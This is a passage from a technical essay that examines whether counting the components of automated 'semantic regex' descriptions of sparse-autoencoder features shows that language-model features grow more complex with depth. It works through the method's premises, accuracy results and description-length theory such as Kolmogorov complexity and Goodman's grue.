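# Description Length as a Measure of How Feature Complexity Grows with Depth in Neural Networks

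## Layers, features and the claim that complexity grows with depth

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. In much of this work, researchers pick out a part of the network, look at the inputs that activate it, and describe what those inputs have in common. The description may be as short as "the word 'on'" or run to several clauses. Some researchers treat the length of the description, or the number of elements in it, as a measure of how complex that part of the network is. In language models this measure rises from the first layers to the last, and they have interpreted the rise as a sign that later layers represent more complex things. That interpretation depends on several assumptions.

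### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for a surname can include information about the word before it. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability studies still use, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

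A layer does not replace what came before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in. After three layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

r₃ = e + o₁ + o₂ + o₃

where e is the token's embedding and o₁ to o₃ are the outputs of the three layers. Nothing drops out of the sum by itself. What layer 1 added is still there at layer 10 unless some layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative, and there are hints that a few neurons and attention heads do exactly that. A researcher who inspects the stream after layer 10 sees that layer's contribution mixed with nine earlier ones and with the original token.

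### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The obvious part to label is the neuron, which *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines as one of the intermediate dimensions of the MLP. Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

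The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested on very small networks. On this view, a network can hold more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The directions are almost at right angles, so the properties interfere with each other only a little, and the interference is tolerable as long as few properties occur together. In one demonstration, a network had to represent five properties in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was rare.

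Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction error (in the standard logarithmic measure) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

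For this reason most recent work describes features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network whose activity tracks some property of the input, and it "fires" when that activity is above zero. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three candidate definitions and adopts one provisionally, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

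To extract features, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one layer. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation vector x into a long list of feature activities, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature fires on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total activity that makes the list sparse. The language model stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from one MLP with 512 neurons.

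### Writing and scoring descriptions automatically

No team can label so many features by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated method, in which GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. To score each description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activity token by token, and OpenAI compared the prediction with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or better. OpenAI also reported that the technique worked poorly on larger models, and suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

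The same procedure is now used for SAE features. One language model, the explainer, writes a description of the feature, and another, the evaluator, scores it. The same model can fill both roles. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for a description. They then gave the evaluator the description and other excerpts. They estimated the cost of describing a million features at 200 dollars.

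The choice of excerpts given to the explainer affects both the length and the accuracy of its description. Many pipelines use only the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that these often produce concise, specific descriptions that miss the feature's weaker activity. Excerpts drawn from the whole range of activity cover more, but the description can become too broad to mean anything.

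Two tests recur in this literature. In the detection test, the evaluator reads a description and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt. In the fuzzing test, the evaluator sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. A description that names the right token but omits the context the feature needs to fire can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of both tests in which guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect description earns 1. From here on, a description counts as adequate if its accuracy reaches a stated threshold on a stated test.

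Both tests concern what makes a feature fire, not its effect on the model afterwards. One can be simple to describe when the other is not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words to do with reputation. Its effect can be described in one word, but the inputs that trigger it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing.

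### From "on" to a politician's surname

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit claim that feature complexity grows with depth. Its explainer describes features in a small formal language instead of free English, so anyone can count the components of a description. For example, one feature fires on the token "on", and its description has a single component, the exact string. Another fires on a politician's last name after the politician's title, and its description has two components, a political title and then a last name. The paper does not say which layers these two features come from. It reports that in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, one-component descriptions like the first make up a larger share of descriptions in early layers than in later ones, and the average number of components rises with depth.

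The claim that complexity grows with depth seems plausible. A model can detect "on" from the current token alone, which is in the residual stream from the start, but detecting the surname requires information about the title just before it, which only attention can bring across. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes features that fire on a token regardless of context from features that depend on context.

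The expectation that features grow more complex with depth is also older than the use of description length to measure it. It took hold in the study of the visual cortex and, much later, of image networks. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) generated pictures of what each neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet detects, and described a build-up from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The layer-by-layer notes in its appendix place a marked jump in complexity at layer 4a, directly after a pooling step, which merges neighbouring positions so that each later unit covers more of the image. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) sorted the units of two other image networks by type and found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers, with parts, objects and scenes more frequent in the fourth and fifth. Human labels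 were most consistent for the fifth layer, while low-level units, especially textures, were harder to label.

In language models, the corresponding progression is from words to meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained probes, simple models that try to read a given property from a network's activations, on eight kinds of linguistic label. Parts of speech became readable earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence where a baseball player "smoked toronto", the probes first classified Toronto as the city, and switched to the team only after the semantic role probe had identified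 it as the thing being smoked.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used a method closer to present practice. They sampled ten MLP units from each layer of a 16-layer language model and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of text that activated each unit most. The students described the patterns they saw and classed each one as shallow or semantic. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one unit in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more prominent from layer 10 on, where one unit in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

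The evidence that complexity grows with depth is mixed. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, cites a study that reported surface features low in the network, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, although performance peaked at the last layer for only one of its semantic tasks and around the middle for three others. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), which looks only at the geometry of the activations, also finds syntax early and hints of semantics late. These studies mostly sorted features or labels by kind, such as colour versus object or wording versus topic. Counting the components of a description could also give a single number to compare across layers.

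### The inference in five premises

Boggust and colleagues call the number of components "a proxy for feature complexity", and their conclusion is about features. It is easy to draw the stronger conclusion that later layers compute more complex things. Inferring this from the observation that descriptions grow longer with depth requires five premises, any of which could be false even if the other four were true.

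1. Descriptions are equally adequate at every layer. Suppose the explainer captures early features exactly and late ones only roughly, or the reverse. Then the lengths at the two ends of the network do not measure the same thing.

2. Descriptions are near the shortest available, and the choice of description language does not decide the ranking. One feature can have many correct descriptions. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "German", which one could also describe, with an extra component, as the word "German" in the context of Germany. The comparison needs descriptions with little padding of this kind. It also needs the layers to keep their order if someone rewrites every description in another reasonable vocabulary.

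3. A longer description means more computation. A description states which inputs make a feature fire. How much work the network does to tell those inputs from others is a separate quantity, and the argument requires the two to rise together.

4. That computation happened in the layer where researchers found the feature. The residual stream carries earlier results forward, so a feature that an SAE extracts at layer 10 may be the work of layer 10, or of layer 3, or of several layers together.

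5. The rise comes from learning, and not from the architecture, the text or the tools. Attention mixes information between tokens even in a network with random weights. The text that researchers run through a model has structure of its own, and so do the habits of the autoencoder, the explainer and the evaluator. For the rise to tell us something about what a model has learned, it has to go beyond what these would produce anyway.

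## Counting the parts of a feature's description

All five premises concern a rise that Boggust and colleagues, a team from MIT and Apple, measured with their formal language. Each description in this language is a "semantic regex", named after regular expressions, or regexes, the patterns programmers use to search text. For example, the regex `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour". A semantic regex works similarly but can also match words by their meaning.

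### The grammar

The documentation of Apple's *Semantic Regex*, the code package that accompanies the paper, sets out the whole language in seven forms. Here X is a piece of text, C is a topic and S is any semantic regex:

- `[:symbol X:]` matches exactly X.
- `[:lexeme X:]` matches X and its grammatical variants. With "color" as X, it also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field X:]` matches words related to X in meaning. With "color" as X, it matches "red" and "blue".
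- `S1 S2` matches S1 followed by S2. This is a sequence.
- `S1|S2` matches either S1 or S2. This is an alternation.
- `S?` matches S or nothing, so S becomes optional.
- `@{:context C:}(S)` matches S only where the text is about C.

Symbols, lexemes and fields are the primitives of the language, and the other four forms combine or restrict them. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". Because S can be any semantic regex, the forms can nest, and descriptions have no maximum length.

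Boggust and colleagues built the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features from many models. When they saw a recurring pattern that the language could not yet express, they considered adding a form for it. They stopped once they could describe every feature they had examined. The vocabulary therefore depends on the patterns they noticed, and a different vocabulary would give different counts.

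### Component count, grammatical depth and abstraction

One of the paper's examples of a complex description is this:

`@{:context political affiliations:}([:symbol left:]|[:symbol right:])`

It is easiest to read from the outside in.

1. The outermost form is a context. It restricts everything inside the round brackets to text about political affiliations.
2. Inside the brackets is an alternation with two branches.
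3. The branches are the symbols "left" and "right".

The description matches "left" in "voters on the left" but not in "turn left at the lights". We can obtain three quantities from this description.

The component count is the number of symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts in a description. Here the count is three because the description contains one context and two symbols. Sequences, alternations and optional marks do not add to the count.

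Grammatical depth is the number of nested levels in the parse tree, the diagram that shows which parts of an expression contain which others. A primitive on its own has depth 1. In the example, the context contains the alternation and the alternation contains the symbols, so the depth is also 3.

Abstraction depends on the kind of primitive. A symbol represents an exact string, a lexeme represents a word in all its forms, and a field represents a meaning. The example uses only symbols, the least abstract kind.

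Removing the alternation bar and moving one bracket shows how much these numbers leave out:

`@{:context political affiliations:}([:symbol left:])[:symbol right:]`

The outermost form is now a sequence in which "left" in a political context is followed directly by "right". The description still has three components, a depth of three, and the same two symbols as primitives, but it matches only "left right", which hardly ever occurs in political text.

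Component count, depth and abstraction also do not always increase together, as the following descriptions show. The first five come from the paper, its prompts or the conference slides, and the last is hypothetical.

| Description, in words | Component count | Grammatical depth | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| the string "on" | 1 | 1 | symbol |
| anything to do with human rights legislation | 1 | 1 | field |
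| "born", then a location, then a date | 3 | 2 | symbol and two fields |
| "left" or "right", in the context of political affiliations | 3 | 3 | two symbols |
| a colour, then "and" or "or", then a colour | 4 | 3 | two fields and two symbols |
| any one of ten listed words | 10 | 2 | ten symbols |

In their slides, Boggust and colleagues use the "born" description as their example of a complex feature. By component count, though, a feature for human rights legislation is as simple as a feature for the word "on". This seems wrong, because recognising human rights legislation requires a model to connect words as different as "asylum" and "extradition". A field's label can be a phrase of any length without adding to the count. A symbol can also contain several words without adding to the count. One worked example in the explainer's prompt treats "times the" as a single symbol, and splitting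 it into two would match the same text with one more component.

Boggust and colleagues plot the average component count at each layer. They plot abstraction separately, by how descriptions are put together (a single primitive, a sequence, an alternation and so on) and which primitives they contain. They do not plot grammatical depth. The functions Apple documents for the code package fetch a feature's data, build the prompt and generate the description, but none counts components or levels. A parser for the seven forms could measure depth and would not take long to write, but nobody has yet shown with this language that later features need more deeply nested descriptions.

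### How the explainer writes a description

The features come from SAEs on the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, Boggust and colleagues used an SAE with 24,576 features at each layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, they used two sets of SAEs, one with about 16,000 features per layer and the other with about 65,000. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both explainer and evaluator.

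For each feature, the explainer receives the ten excerpts that activate it most strongly, each up to 32 tokens long. Every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum activity is marked, and neighbouring marked tokens merge into one span. The prompt defines the language, gives four worked examples and sets out a procedure. The explainer first looks inside the marked spans. It should use a symbol if they share an exact phrase, a lexeme if they share a word in different forms, and a field if they share only a meaning. It should write the semantic regex "with the fewest components that precisely describes the pattern". It then looks at the topic of the excerpts and adds a context if all ten share a topic that the description does not already imply. In one of the worked examples, the marked word is "for" and every excerpt is computer code, so the answer has two components,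 the symbol "for" and the context of coding.

Asking for the fewest components is sensible because the second premise requires descriptions close to the shortest available, and without this instruction an explainer would probably pad its descriptions. But GPT-4o-mini writes only one description per feature, and the pipeline doesn't look for a shorter one. It is unknown how close the counts come to the minimum, or whether the gap stays the same from layer to layer.

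Two settings also affect the count. First, the explainer sees only the strongest excerpts, and Paulo and colleagues had already found that such excerpts lead to concise descriptions that miss a feature's weaker activity. The count therefore covers only the top end of each feature's range. Second, the method marks tokens above 30% of the maximum. The free-English method that serves as the main comparison uses 60%, and Boggust and colleagues lowered the threshold because this gave more consistent marks. A lower threshold also gives longer spans. If late-layer features stay active over longer stretches of text than early-layer features do, the explainer will see longer spans for them and may write longer sequences for that reason alone. The paper does not test this possibility.

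### The rise across layers

For the complexity analysis, Boggust and colleagues generated descriptions for 1,000 features per layer in each of the three sets of SAEs. The average number of components "steadily increases across layers" as combinations, especially sequences and alternations, replace one-component descriptions. Among the primitives, lexemes become less common and fields more common.

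The paper shows the size of the rise only in a plot, with no number in the text. The slides state the trend without numbers, and the paper's interactive results page gives averages for each method and model but not for each layer. The page does list 25,990 semantic regexes for one set of Gemma SAEs and 25,957 for the other, close to 1,000 for each of the model's 26 layers, which should be enough for someone else to recount the components. For GPT-2 it lists 1,838, far fewer than the 12,000 or so in the analysis.

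The length of a description gives a rough idea of how many components it has. In a separate sample of 100 features per layer, the median semantic regex was 41 characters long, and the middle half ran from 19 to 59 characters. Two components take at least 22 characters, including brackets and labels, so at least a quarter of the descriptions have exactly one component. The politician's surname after a title, with two components, takes 44 characters, and "born", a location and a date take 49. Most descriptions therefore probably have between one and three components. If so, the average can't vary much between layers, and the total increase from the first layer to the last may be one or two components, unless a minority of very long descriptions raises the averages in late layers.

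A small rise in the average count can still be real. If the counts within a layer have a standard deviation of 1.5 components, which is a guess, the average of 1,000 features has a standard error of 1.5/√1000, or about 0.05 components. A steady rise of even half a component over a dozen layers would then be very unlikely to come from sampling error.

The increase in fields is further evidence that something about the features changes with depth. One field can replace several symbols, which reduces the number of components. For example, the explainer can describe "red", "blue" and "green" with three symbols or one field, and it is prompted to prefer the field. If late descriptions differed from early ones only in having more fields, they should be shorter. They are longer, so the explainer found more to describe in late features even while using more of the broadest primitive.

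The increase in alternations is harder to interpret. An alternation can describe one idea with two forms, as "left" or "right" does in politics, but Boggust and colleagues concede that some only list the separate meanings of a feature that responds to unrelated things. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described, with its four unrelated triggers, would need four fields with alternations between them. That makes four components, twice as many as the politician's surname, although the neuron may only recognise four familiar kinds of text. SAEs are supposed to separate such mixtures, but they sometimes fail. If they fail more often in late layers, the component count will rise there without any single meaning becoming more complex.

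Sequences are better evidence that later features are more complex, because they require information from more than one position in the text, as the politician's surname does. Recounting without alternations, or counting only their longest branch, would separate the two explanations. The analysis also has no untrained network for comparison. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that it needs one.

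### Accuracy compared with free English

Short descriptions are easy to write if they don't have to be accurate, so Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two established methods for describing features in ordinary English, again using GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. Token-act-pair follows OpenAI's 2023 method and gives the explainer five excerpts as lists of tokens with activity values from 0 to 10. Max-acts follows Paulo and colleagues and gives the explainer 20 excerpts with the active tokens marked.

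They used six tests. Detection and fuzzing work as described earlier, with 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and guessing earns 0.5. The other four are these:

- Clarity: the evaluator writes new text to fit the description, and the score depends on whether this text activates the feature more than random text does.
- Responsiveness: the evaluator judges which excerpts fit the description, and the score depends on how well these judgements separate activating excerpts from random ones. Here and in the clarity test, guessing earns 0.
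- Purity: the judgements are of the same kind, but the score is average precision, which falls when the description also fits excerpts on which the feature is silent.
- Faithfulness: the researchers amplify the feature or switch it off while the model continues a random text, and the evaluator judges whether the description fits what the model writes.

The averages for max-acts and semantic regexes, over 100 features per layer, were as follows.

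| Test | GPT-2, max-acts | GPT-2, semantic regex | Gemma 16k, max-acts | Gemma 16k, semantic regex | Gemma 65k, max-acts | Gemma 65k, semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
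| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Max-acts has a higher average than semantic regexes in 17 of the 18 comparisons, so Boggust and colleagues are generous in concluding that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. Their conclusion relies on a statistical test of non-inferiority, meaning that one method falls short of another by less than a set margin. Semantic regexes pass this test against max-acts in five cases: clarity for all three sets of SAEs, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma SAEs. They do better against token-act-pair, beating it on clarity for all three sets and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of the three.

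Semantic regexes are weakest on purity, where they score lower than both English methods on all three sets. On the interactive results page, Boggust and colleagues report average purity for a somewhat larger GPT-2 sample, with 60% for semantic regexes and 77% for max-acts. Missing conditions in the descriptions could explain this. For example, if a feature fires on days of the week only in event announcements, but its description just has a field for days of the week, the description will also match diary entries and timetables, which lowers its purity. The missing condition would have been another component, so some component counts are probably too low. The true rise is steeper than the measured one if missing conditions are more common in late layers than in early ones, and flatter if they are more common in early layers. Averages over all layers cannot be used to tell which is the case,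 and an accuracy threshold for each layer would be the natural remedy.

The low faithfulness scores matter less for the question of complexity, because semantic regexes describe the text that triggers a feature, while faithfulness tests the feature's effect on what the model writes next. The score also seems to depend heavily on which models write and judge the descriptions. On the results page, faithfulness for max-acts on GPT-2 is 32% with GPT-4o-mini in both roles and 6% with the larger GPT-4o, though the two samples of features differ in size.

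Boggust and colleagues tested whether using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini as the explainer would change their findings on accuracy, using 520 GPT-2 features. The comparison between methods changed little, and the purity of semantic regexes rose from 0.68 to 0.74. They did not report component counts for the two explainers. A stronger explainer could lengthen descriptions by including conditions that GPT-4o-mini misses, or shorten them by replacing a list of symbols with one field that covers them. Either effect could differ between early and late layers, so component counts for both explainers would be useful.

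### Consistency and the user study

If two features respond to nearly the same text, their descriptions should be nearly the same. Language models often contain such redundant features, and Boggust and colleagues tested how consistently each method describes them. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. This consistency makes counting more reasonable than it would be with free English, where the length of a description depends a good deal on phrasing. The median max-acts description was 139 characters long, and much of that was padding. For a feature that fires on the number 54, the max-acts description was a sentence about years, times and numeric references "frequently associated with events", while the semantic regex was the symbol "54".

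About two thirds of the semantic regexes in the test differed where they would ideally have matched. Some differences don't affect the count, such as a field labeled "dates" in one description and "calendar dates" in the other, but others do. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that one feature can have several valid descriptions, as with the "German" feature, whose description could have one component or two. Averaging over 1,000 features removes the random part of this variation but not a consistent tendency, such as adding a context more often when the excerpts are long news articles than when they are lists or code.

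The user study tested whether people can use the descriptions. The participants were 24 AI experts from the team's own organisation. Each read six descriptions, three in English and three as semantic regexes, and for each one wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the difference in the feature's activity between the two kinds of phrase. Participants scored higher with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features. Extra detail in the English descriptions sometimes misled them. For example, one feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its English description also mentioned anticipation of future events. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about the meaning of the phrase "expected to", in which nobody was anticipating anything, and the feature fired strongly on it.

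For two features, English descriptions did substantially better than semantic regexes. One fires on days of the week within full sentences, but its semantic regex had only a field for days of the week. Many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions can be too terse. This regex has a component count of one, although the feature also depends on the surrounding sentence.

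The study does not test the component count as a measure of complexity. The researchers had checked the descriptions of all 12 features by hand, and each description scored above 75% on detection. Only three of the features came from the last four layers. Participants predicted what activates a feature, but nobody asked them whether features with more components seemed more complex or were harder to predict. Either answer would have been a useful independent check on the method.

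### Related work on other models

No published study appears to have repeated the component count on a newer model. The evidence for the trend therefore comes from GPT-2 Small (2019) and Gemma-2-2B (2024), both far smaller than the models that companies now deploy. Three other studies address related questions.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also developed a structured format that builds descriptions from components. Their explainer revises each description over several rounds, and they use it to study how complexity and polysemanticity change across layers. Treating the two separately is an advantage, given the trouble with alternations. They also criticise the usual practice of testing descriptions on random text. They instead use sentences similar to those that activate the feature, and they report that this falsifies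 wrong descriptions more effectively. The tests of semantic regexes used random excerpts, which seldom contain the near misses that would expose a missing condition.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a much larger rise, but in a different quantity. The researchers trained SAEs on a transformer that reads medical records and counted how many different tokens activate each feature. At layer 0, 45.7% of the features fired on only one type of token. By layer 6, the average feature fired on 29.9 types, about ten times as many as at layer 0, and the share of features confined to one clinical category had fallen from 85.3% to 4.4%. The researchers call this an increase in feature complexity. In a semantic regex, however, 30 tokens for related diagnoses could be a single field, with a component count of one. Their measure is closer to abstraction,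 and the result agrees with the increase in fields that Boggust and colleagues found. One caution is that the SAEs reproduced the activations almost perfectly at layer 0 but least well at layer 6, where the features were most spread out.

*From Input to Output* (2026) compared how well an explainer does at different depths, but did not measure complexity. Descriptions of what triggers a feature were most reliable at layer 0, where they scored 0.96 both for covering the feature's activity and for rejecting text just outside it. The explainer is an agent that tests and revises its descriptions over several rounds. Revision helped most at layer 18, where the score for linking a feature's triggers to its effects on the output rose from 2.62 to 3.94. Many features there were semantic ones whose descriptions improved a lot only after repeated attempts. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini had one attempt at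 each semantic regex, at every layer.

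## Why description length depends on the description language

Boggust and colleagues expect to add or alter forms in their language as researchers learn more about features. The second premise holds only if the layers keep their order despite such changes and the explainer finds descriptions close to the shortest available. Mathematicians have studied both conditions in the case of computer programs.

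### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at a general measure of description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, in a given programming language, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of "ab" repeated a thousand times has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a string of 2,000 random letters, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself. Kolmogorov complexity ignores the program's running time, which a related measure called logical depth takes into account. We can extend the definition to a feature by finding the shortest program that takes in a text and outputs the tokens on which the feature fires.

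The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. A language is universal if it can express any computation, as Python and C can. Write K₁(s) and K₂(s) for the complexity of s in two universal languages. By the invariance theorem, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, written in language 1, that runs programs in language 2. The interpreter and the shortest program for s in language 2 together form a program in language 1 that outputs s, so K₁(s) is at most K₂(s) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on s.

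For very long strings, c can be negligible. If c is a million bits and two strings differ in complexity by a billion, both languages put them in the same order. Semantic regexes are much shorter. Most of them probably have one to three components, and each component takes roughly 20 to 50 bits under the coding scheme described below. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits, so c can exceed every difference in description length between layers.

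We can rank any finite set of features by simplicity in whatever order we like. We add one new command to Python for each feature, with shorter commands for the features we want to rank as simpler. The extended language is still universal, so the theorem still applies to it.

The theorem doesn't cover semantic regexes. Its proof requires each language to run an interpreter for the other, which semantic regexes can't do because they have no loops, memory or arithmetic. Without an interpreter, there is no fixed c. If we delete fields from the language, a feature for colour words needs a list of perhaps a dozen symbols, and a feature for first names needs thousands. A feature for whole numbers has no complete description, because the list would be infinite.

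### Why an explainer can only give an upper bound

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To see why, suppose a program of one million bits could. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, uses the first program to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first string whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. But the second program is the first plus a short loop, so it is little more than a million bits long. It prints a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction.

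We can still find upper bounds, since the complexity of s is at most the length of any program that outputs s. But we cannot in general prove that no shorter program exists.

Finding the shortest adequate semantic regex for a feature would take too much computation. A researcher could in principle list all descriptions in order of length and test each one. But if labels are single words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10¹⁴ ways to fill in a description with three components, and each would need a run of the evaluator. The number of components in the explainer's single description is an upper bound on the minimum only if that description is adequate.

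Upper bounds on description length can also rise with depth when the minimum lengths don't. If the explainer finds the shortest description of nearly every early feature but adds an unnecessary component to half of the late ones, that alone raises the average by about half a component. Late features may well be harder to summarise, so this could account for part of the measured rise.

### The same features in two vocabularies

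Suppose one feature fires on any of twelve colour words and another fires on the token "on". If the description language has fields, each feature takes one component. Without fields, "on" still takes one, but the colour feature takes twelve because its description is an alternation of twelve symbols. A third feature fires on "left" or "right" in the context of political affiliations. Its description contains no field, so it takes three components in both languages. It is therefore more complex than the colour feature in the language with fields, but much simpler in the language without them.

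We can also count the bits needed for the names inside the components. Suppose each component takes 2 bits to specify which of the four kinds it is (symbol, lexeme, field or context), plus 15.6 bits for each word of its label, enough to pick one word out of 50,000. We don't count brackets and other marks, to keep the sums simple.

| What the feature fires on | Components, with fields | Components, without fields | Bits, with fields |
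|---|---|---|---|
| the token "on" | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| any of twelve colour words | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| "times" followed by "the" | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| anything to do with human rights legislation | 1 | dozens at least | 49 |
| "left" or "right", in the context of political affiliations | 3 | 3 | 68 |

The feature for human rights legislation has one component, like "on", but takes nearly three times as many bits to describe. It also takes more bits than "times" followed by "the", which has two components. Writing "times the" as a single symbol halves the component count but only shortens the description from 35 bits to 33.

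A better code would use fewer bits for more common words. The standard rule is that a word making up a fraction p of all text gets −log₂ p bits. If "on" is one word in 150 and "extradition" is one in a million, "on" takes about 7 bits and "extradition" about 20, even though each is a single symbol.

None of these schemes counts the bits needed to define the labels. The field for colours takes few bits only because the evaluator already knows which words are colours. If we had to define the field by listing its twelve words, the definition would take 211 bits. This would save nothing for a single colour feature, because we could put the list directly into the description using the same number of bits. With two colour features, the definition and two uses of it take 246 bits, against 422 for writing the list twice. A researcher could choose a whole vocabulary this way, keeping each form that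 reduces the total length. However, the result would depend on the sample of features, and a vocabulary fitted mostly to early layers would make early features look simple.

The rise that Boggust and colleagues measured would probably be steeper or flatter with a different vocabulary. Fields are more common in later layers, so deleting them would lengthen late descriptions most and probably make the rise steeper. Deleting lexemes, which are more common in early layers, would mostly lengthen early descriptions and flatten the rise. Adding a form for a common sequence, such as a title followed by a name, would also flatten it by shortening late descriptions.

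Ambiguities in the current language also affect the count. For example, it does not specify whether the symbol "fruit" also matches "Fruit". Boggust and colleagues report that the explainer sometimes writes one symbol and sometimes an alternation of both spellings, so the same feature can have one component or two. They suggest adding a flag for ignoring capitals. They also suggest more specific fields, because they describe a feature that fires on names such as "Taylor Swift" with a field for musicians, which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it. It seems reasonable to count a field for "musician, name" as either one component or two. Nobody appears to have published a recount with a changed vocabulary, although a recount would directly test the second premise.

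### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its general form using the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. In English, "grue" needs a long definition and "green" needs none. But a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. The two sets of definitions are equally long, so we can't use length to show that green is simpler than grue until we decide which words are basic.

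A network could have features of this kind. Suppose one feature fires on colour words in the first half of a text and on number words in the second half, and another does the reverse. Each has a long description in English, but in a language with those two features as its basic terms, describing "colour word" would require both terms and a condition on position.

*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, 2016) gives an example from logic. Compare "red or square" with "red or square, but not both". If the basic terms are "and", "or" and "not", the second description is longer, because we have to write it as "red and not square, or square and not red". If "or else", meaning one or the other but not both, is also a basic term, the two descriptions are equally long.

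### Anchoring the language to people

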